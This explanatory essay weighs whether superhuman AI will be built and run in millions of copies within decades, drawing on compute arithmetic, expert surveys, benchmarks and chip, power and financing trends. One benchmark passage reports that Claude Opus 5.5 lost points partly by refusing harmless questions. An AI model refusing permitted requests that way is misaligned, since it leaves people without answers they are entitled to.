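# Would superhuman AI be built and run in millions of copies within decades, and what would restricting its development require?

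## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to law and scientific research. No such system exists as of December 2026. The claim is that companies will build one within decades and then run millions of copies at once, each working on its own task. Some developers are openly working toward this. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Other people want governments to slow or forbid such work. Whether they are right to worry, and what a law would have to restrict, depends on which parts of the claim are true.

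Present systems are already part of the way to superhuman AI. The most capable ones work as agents, which receive a goal, write and run code, read the results and carry on without a person at each step. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, grades tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November update that the best models now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof fills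 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later. Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI finish only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided. This result is so far below METR's probably because METR has mostly used self-contained problems that a program can score, while a laboratory's daily work is messier.

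### Six steps

For the claim to come true, six things have to hold.

1. Superhuman AI is possible. No measurement settles this in advance. The nearest things to evidence are the tasks that models already do and surveys that ask researchers when they expect a given milestone, and the answers depend heavily on the milestone.

2. Its inputs keep growing. Developers get better models by spending more computation on them and by finding methods that need less of it. Forecasts of chip production, electricity supply and investment bear on the computation; measured rates of algorithmic progress bear on the methods.

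3. The growth is enough, within decades. Trends could hold for years and still stop short. Anthropic allows that the judgment of a great researcher might not come from more compute and data at all, though it thinks a stall unlikely. The relevant estimates are models that turn trends into dates, and much in them hangs on how far AI speeds up AI research. METR recently suggested that it might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

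4. Copies of the trained system are cheap. What matters here is how many the available chips could run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, put OpenAI's capacity in 2025 at about 7 million human-equivalent workers on the tasks its models could do, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

5. Someone pays to run them. An hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if OpenAI's GPT-5 does, by Epoch AI's reckoning. Where agents are good enough, people already pay: Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single top researcher's coding agents.

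6. Nobody stops it. Governments could intervene, and developers could hold back. In June 2026 Anthropic itself urged an industry-wide pause, Fortune (2026) reported, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This step turns on whether there is a limit that outsiders can check and that rivals would keep.

Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 53% chance. The steps are not independent. Strong demand makes continued growth more likely, because income from running copies pays for the next round of chips.

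A restriction works by blocking one of the steps. No law can change whether superhuman AI is possible or stop a file from being easy to copy, but laws can affect other steps. A legal limit on the computation that goes into one model (a compute cap) restricts the inputs. Rules on who may operate large data centres can limit the number of copies, and a tax on running models would make people less willing to pay for them. Keeping a step blocked is harder, because better methods give the same capability for less computation. A limit that keeps superhuman AI out of reach in one year may not do so ten years later.

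### Models, weights, tokens and chips

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which nobody sets by hand. LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in February 2023, has 65 billion of them. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model.

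The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be common words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In English, a token is about three quarters of a word. Epoch AI also uses tokens to compare machines with people. It assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.

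A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. It is the unit of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Chips in large training runs run at only 30 to 50% of their peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

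A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses such chips and their power supply, cooling and cabling. Nvidia's recent systems put 72 chips in one rack. By Epoch AI's count, the world had 1.9 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 1.5 million of its GB300 chips at the end of 2025. AI servers use a lot of electricity. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, and the chips themselves use a little over half of that.

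Training is the calculation that produces the weights, which start as random numbers. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of real text. The backward pass then calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model. It involves only forward passes, one for each new token, and doesn't change the weights.

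### What training and running cost

Two rules of thumb give the compute for either job:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

The factors of 2 and 6 both go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that the 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition each weight takes part in per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes corrections for each layer's inputs as well as its weights. This adds 4 operations per weight per token, for a total of 6.

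The rules need two corrections. First, many recent models consist of separate blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for any one token, so only the parameters used for that token count. Second, the rules leave out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. The amount stays small while the text is much shorter than about twelve times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent one token), but an agent that works for hours on a large body of code can exceed that length.

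LLaMA-65B is a convenient example because Meta published its details. It has 6.5 × 10¹⁰ parameters and trained on about 1.4 × 10¹² tokens, so training took 6 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ × 1.4 × 10¹² ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's database. Running it takes 2 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ = 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A single V100 at 30% of its peak speed would need about 460 years to train the model and about a three-hundredth of a second to produce one token (ignoring that the weights would not fit in its memory). The compute used for training could run the model for 4.2 trillion tokens. At 240,000 tokens a day, that is about 17.5 million days of human thought by volume, though LLaMA-65B's output is clearly below expert quality.

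The same calculation works for the newest models, but developers rarely publish the numbers it requires. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The estimates it labels "speculative" in its database of models could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction.

### Train once, deploy many

A developer pays to train a model once, and each further copy costs only the chips and electricity that run it, whereas every new surgeon takes decades to educate. Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many". It points out that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs a few dozen. Each instance usually serves many requests at the same time, so there are more tasks in progress than instances. A developer can justify spending a billion dollars on training,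 which no university could spend on educating one physicist, because the expense is spread over every copy the developer runs.

Epoch AI also makes the stronger claim that doubling the number of chips more than doubles what the AI systems produce. Let T be the compute spent on training, I the compute spent on inference, and f(T, I) the output. The argument assumes, first, that twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g depends only on training compute. Second, it assumes that a developer can divide training compute by x and still get the same output by multiplying inference compute by xᶜ, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ). Setting x equal to T then makes output proportional to I × Tᶜ. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though this is very uncertain. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output,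 because it runs twice as many copies and each produces twice as much per unit of inference compute. A human workforce can also gain from better methods, but it can't copy its trained members.

The size of this effect depends on the assumptions. Training compute can typically be traded for inference compute only over a few factors of ten, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The calculation also holds prices fixed, although a large supply of cheap output would lower what each unit earns. Doubling the number of copies does not always double the work done. If an experiment takes a month, a thousand copies waiting for the result do not shorten it. But the claim about millions of copies requires only that another copy cost a small fraction of what the first one did, which is a much weaker condition than increasing returns and follows from the weights being a file.

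The trade between training and inference also means that a developer with enough chips to train a large model will normally have enough to run it widely. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes a hypothetical company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it used ten times as much for training, it could serve its users equally well with a tenth of the inference compute, and its total would fall from 101 units to 20. As long as multiplying one by ten allows the other to be divided by ten, total compute is lowest when the two are equal. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's split in 2025 was not far from equal, with about 44% of its computing capacity going to inference and the rest to training and experiments.

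## Choosing a milestone and reading expert surveys

In October 2026 the State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2027. A few months earlier, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had put AGI in 2050. It is hard to tell how far the two forecasts disagree, because AGI has no fixed meaning. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich's prediction will be hard to grade a year from now because it doesn't define AGI. The institute had told its experts exactly what would count as AGI, and a date for superhuman AI means little without a similar definition.

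### Four milestones

Forecasters often use four successive milestones. For each one, it helps to ask what an outsider would see if a company had reached it.

The lowest milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a company as having one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI. Companies are unlikely to test this, so outsiders would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a company moving its engineers to other work and still producing software at the same pace. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic has an Automated Coder, because the share of code AI writes doesn't show who decides what to build or who notices mistakes.

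A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place this milestone roughly where a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. A fair test would be to give both teams the same chips for a year and compare the models they produce. The company's staff would probably recognize the milestone well before outsiders did, because they would notice when overruling the AI's choice of experiments was no longer worthwhile.

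Top-Expert-Dominating AI extends the comparison from AI research to virtually all mental work, so it means the same thing as superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project first required such a system to be at least as good as top experts and later required it to be better, but this difference matters less than the difficulty of measuring either. Experts in many occupations would have to compare the system's work with that of their best colleagues, without knowing which was which. Testing on that scale is feasible. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government list. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the AI success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds,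 it will reach 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030. But success in that projection means work of "minimally sufficient quality", so a system could succeed nearly every time and still be far worse than the best lawyer or engineer.

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed threshold for "much better". Human judges are less useful at this level because they may not recognise work that is beyond them. The clearest evidence would be results in many fields that people can check but no expert could have produced, such as proofs, effective drugs and accurate forecasts. Such results in mathematics alone would show only superhuman mathematical ability.

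### Able, reliable, deployed

All four milestones are ambiguous in another way. Reaching one could mean that a system succeeds at a task given enough attempts, that it does the task reliably, or that a business has handed the task over to it. These can happen years apart, and people who argue about whether AI "can" do a job often have different ones in mind.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between ability and reliability on easy questions. They wrote questions that take only common sense or a look at a picture, such as how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model on a mid-2026 panel got it wrong and at least three of four people got it right. Each question has three close variants that change names, order or layout but not the reasoning. The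 test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and 58% come with an image.

Eighteen models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of single attempts that succeed. The main score in *Humanity's First Exam* is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which makes sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. If c of the six attempts at a question succeeded, the chance that four attempts picked from those six are all correct is

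C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things out of n. The score for the group is the product of this over its four questions. It is an unforgiving measure. A model that fails once in its 24 attempts at a group has a single-attempt score of 96%, but its score for the group is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% and 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of single attempts right but only 63.0% on the stricter score, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors in perceiving an image. Longer reasoning hardly helped with these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its stricter score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following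 questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do such tasks and fail because they are inconsistent. This explanation fits the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, less well than the others. If its errors were random, its 97.8% success rate would produce sixteen correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so 92.4% of the time because it mostly fails the same few questions every time, which looks more like a missing ability. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. The people who tried the original questions got 90.8% right, but the researchers had already dropped the questions that people found hardest, and nobody asked them to answer each question sixteen times. The test also overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, since it includes only questions that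 at least one model had already got wrong.

Still, it is a good test of the definitions. Claude Fable 5.2, from the same family as the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis, scored 73.7% on questions that take a person about a minute. Such a system could be an Automated Coder, because software work seldom requires counting objects in images. The phrase "virtually all" in the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI allows a few odd failures, but a system that often misreads images could hardly replace the best radiologists. A definition that requires AI to do "every task" excludes such a system.

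### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The best-known survey of AI researchers used such a definition. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses. For each milestone, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and the probability of reaching the milestone by then. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The "median" people quote from this survey is the year the averaged curve passes 50%.

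The survey had two questions about complete automation. Some respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence, which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others were asked about full automation of labour, which exists once machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

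These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so once machines can do every task, it shouldn't take another 69 years before they can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. They may also have pictured physical work, or employers replacing their staff, despite the instructions. Because two such similar questions produced dates this far apart, neither date deserves much weight by itself.

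A smaller change in the question's format also had a large effect on the forecasts. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's by 2057, 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting curves to the answers and combining them also requires several judgment calls.

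Two surveys can use the same name for different milestones. An older questionnaire, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply.

### Newer panels and forecasting sites

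The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as an AI system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

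The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 on a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines medians of separate answers, but it makes the headline date about seven years later.

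Other groups forecast much earlier dates. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question that defines AGI by four conditions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the nearly 2,000 responses averaged a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026. The median on Metaculus was once 50 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets' central estimates were also in the 2030s in early 2026.

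Definitions alone can't explain such differences. LEAP's milestone is in most ways easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence, because it excludes physical work and the AI can fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost more than a person. Someone with consistent views would probably expect it sooner. Yet when surveyed in 2026, LEAP's experts predicted a later year for their milestone than AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had predicted for high-level machine intelligence. Some of LEAP's experts may have allowed for the time it takes to put a product on sale and convince half the panel. The rest of the difference presumably comes from who answered and in what format.

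### Checking a forecast

Experts' answers vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers see unreleased models, but their money and careers also depend on those models. The response rate also matters. Only 15% of those who received the 2023 survey replied. Grace and colleagues had kept the invitation vague about the survey's subject and offered $50. They found no sign of a large bias, though they could check for it only partly. For a standing panel such as LEAP, how the organisers chose its members matters more.

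It helps to check the exact question a survey asked, even when the source is careful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was certain that 23% would pick it would see no chance that most of the panel would. The institute corrected the post after readers complained. Readers can also mistake a forecaster's most likely year for the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

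Most forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median answer from over 1,000 researchers was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems, came less than two years after the December 2024 survey. This spring, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Three days before their survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated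 progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a worse record for company leaders. Of five prominent predictions that had come due by September 2026, one had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The five predictions are a poor sample because they were chosen for their prominence, and Amodei's was not absurd, given how much of Anthropic's own code Claude writes. Still, survey respondents seem to have expected test results and solutions to hard problems too late, while company leaders seem to have made broad claims about work and intelligence too early.

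Forecasters' accuracy over one year doesn't show whose twenty-year forecasts are right. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025 test results about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores but disagree about whether high scores bring AI any closer to doing whole jobs.

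A forecast may also assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody does. LEAP's definition of AGI has no such condition, so a panellist who expects a worldwide ban should name a later year. Conditions can change an estimate a lot. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and an 18% chance if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

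Many researchers now take the idea of a deliberate slowdown seriously. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the two surveys used different samples and questions. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs the forecast that assumes no restriction. A forecast that already assumes restriction will put superhuman AI further off, and using that later date to argue that restriction is unnecessary would be circular.

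## Projecting the growth of computing power

Forecasts of superhuman AI usually start from compute, because outsiders can measure it better than the other inputs. Chip makers and cloud companies publish accounts, and satellites photograph data centres. A projection begins with the compute used in the largest training run and the total capacity of the world's AI chips. The compute used in the largest runs has grown much faster than the supply of chips, but it can't do so indefinitely.

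### Where compute stands

Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 900 times the compute used to train LLaMA-65B. Since 2020, the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that pace, the largest run would now be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this, because the developers of leading closed models have revealed little about their compute since early 2025.

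Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), based on each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Around 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Most of the sales estimates behind the total could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

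The stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the capacity sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the stock grows about 2.5-fold in 2026, chip makers will have sold about 50 million H100e in total by the end of December. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

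Five of the best-known AI developers used a little under 40% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Much of the remaining computing power probably runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media.

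Final training runs get only part of the compute that isn't serving users. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments. Companies run such experiments to find the best training recipe before they commit to a long, expensive run, as researchers explain in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

A final training run can use a small share of a developer's computing power, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that speed, it does about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so training Grok 4 would take 40,000 H100s one year. All the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have done it in about eight days. A developer can therefore make its largest run many times larger without buying more chips, by running fewer experiments or serving fewer users. This is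 how training runs have been able to grow faster than the chip supply.

### What the growth consists of

The growth of a training run has three factors:

growth in compute = growth in hardware spending × growth in performance per dollar × growth in length of run

Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. For compute to grow fivefold a year, spending on hardware must have grown about 2.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49 ÷ 1.4). As a check, multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in run length gives about 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for training costs. The agreement is partly luck, because the measurements cover different years.

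The same method works for the world's chips. The hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres, have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying this 1.7-fold growth by 1.49 gives the observed 2.5-fold growth in new capacity. The growth can also be split into the increase in the number of chips and the increase in each chip's speed. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, to 2 million H100e.

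The length of training runs will stop growing first. A run of more than about nine months is a poor use of money, since a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach nine months around 2027, though it could be any time from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth in computing power will fall to 3.6-fold, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

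Performance per dollar can keep improving for longer, but unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, its average growth has been closer to 30% a year than 49%.

Spending contributes the most and has the clearest limit. The leading developers can put off reaching that limit for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their capacity can grow only as fast as the chip industry.

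### Power, chips, memory, money and data

*Electric power.* A data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing capacity of any known site, the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

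A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so developers must start now on much of what they want running in 2028. They are short mainly of land that already has permits and a large grid connection. Anthropic got around this by using five sites at once, from several developers, for a total of 1.43 gigawatts.

Estimates of AI's power needs in 2030 differ widely. Majkut, McGeady and colleagues, in *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, expect AI to need 40 to 90 gigawatts of new power and the equivalent of 80 to 160 million H100 chips by then. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites an AI Futures Project estimate of 435 gigawatts. The chip projection already looks too low, because at the present rate of sales the world will pass 80 million H100 equivalents in 2027. Growth is unlikely to stop before 2028 because data centres are already under construction, though local votes could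 block some of them.

*Chip production.* A factory first makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Advanced packaging then joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, not logic dies, so adding only logic-die factories would have produced few extra AI chips. Majkut and colleagues calculate that leading-edge chip production would have to grow 72% to 96% a year to reach their 2030 totals. That is slower than recent growth in AI chip capacity, but few industries keep up such a rate for long.

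*Memory.* High-bandwidth memory sits next to the logic die and supplies it with the model's weights. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by spring 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. A memory shortage limits running models even more than training them, because the chip must reread the weights for each new token. H100e don't account for memory. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses a measure that includes memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold. Memory is scarce, but designers have also been getting more out of each chip.

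Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, which was still too little to meet demand. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of the five largest hyperscalers would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company in that position has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings.

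Revenue is far smaller than investment, but it is growing faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's $25 billion by February. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The price of renting chips also rose 30% in four months early this year, after years of falling by about 30% annually, evidently because demand exceeded supply.

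Observers disagree about whether lenders will cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. It combines Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt with McKinsey's projection of 156 gigawatts by 2030 to reach a total cost of nearly $7 trillion.

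The terms of Anthropic's debt support parts of both views. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips, but the chip company Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of it. Investors demanded 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. The unprotected lenders were also last in line for repayment, so the lack of Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference. Lending on this scale can continue as long as rich suppliers will bear most of the risk. A few of them can do that for tens of billions of dollars, but it is much less clear that they could do it for trillions.

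*Training data.* Longterm Wiki gives Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of good public text as about 300 trillion tokens, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained once on all 300 trillion tokens would then have 15 trillion parameters, and its training would take 6 × 1.5 × 10¹³ × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On the fivefold trend, training compute would reach that level around the start of 2028.

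Developers can continue past that point by training on the same text several times, having models write new text, or using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. It is uncertain how well these substitutes work at a much larger scale. More text also doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more text than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

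### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether these limits would stop the growth of training runs before 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, and that a single site might supply 1 to 5 gigawatts of power for it. The power forecast already looks conservative, since the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached about 1.1 gigawatts this year. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030, training runs would have to grow 3.3-fold a year from the size of Grok 4's, which is well below the historical trend. But without estimates for the newest models, nobody can tell whether runs are growing that fast.

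Forecasts from 2025 were also slightly too low on hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. Starting from the 200,000 chips in xAI's first Colossus data centre in March 2025, that rate gives about 930,000 H100e by November 2026, whereas Colossus 2 had 1.5 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow tenfold from March 2025, to 100 million H100e by December 2027. That growth rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025 and 41 million at the end of 2026. The actual figures are about 20 million and probably 50 million.

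Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a conservative scenario in which disappointing progress limits spending on hardware for the largest run in 2030 to $30 billion. New Carlisle has already cost about $35 billion, including buildings. The largest cluster in 2030 costs $200 billion in the median scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

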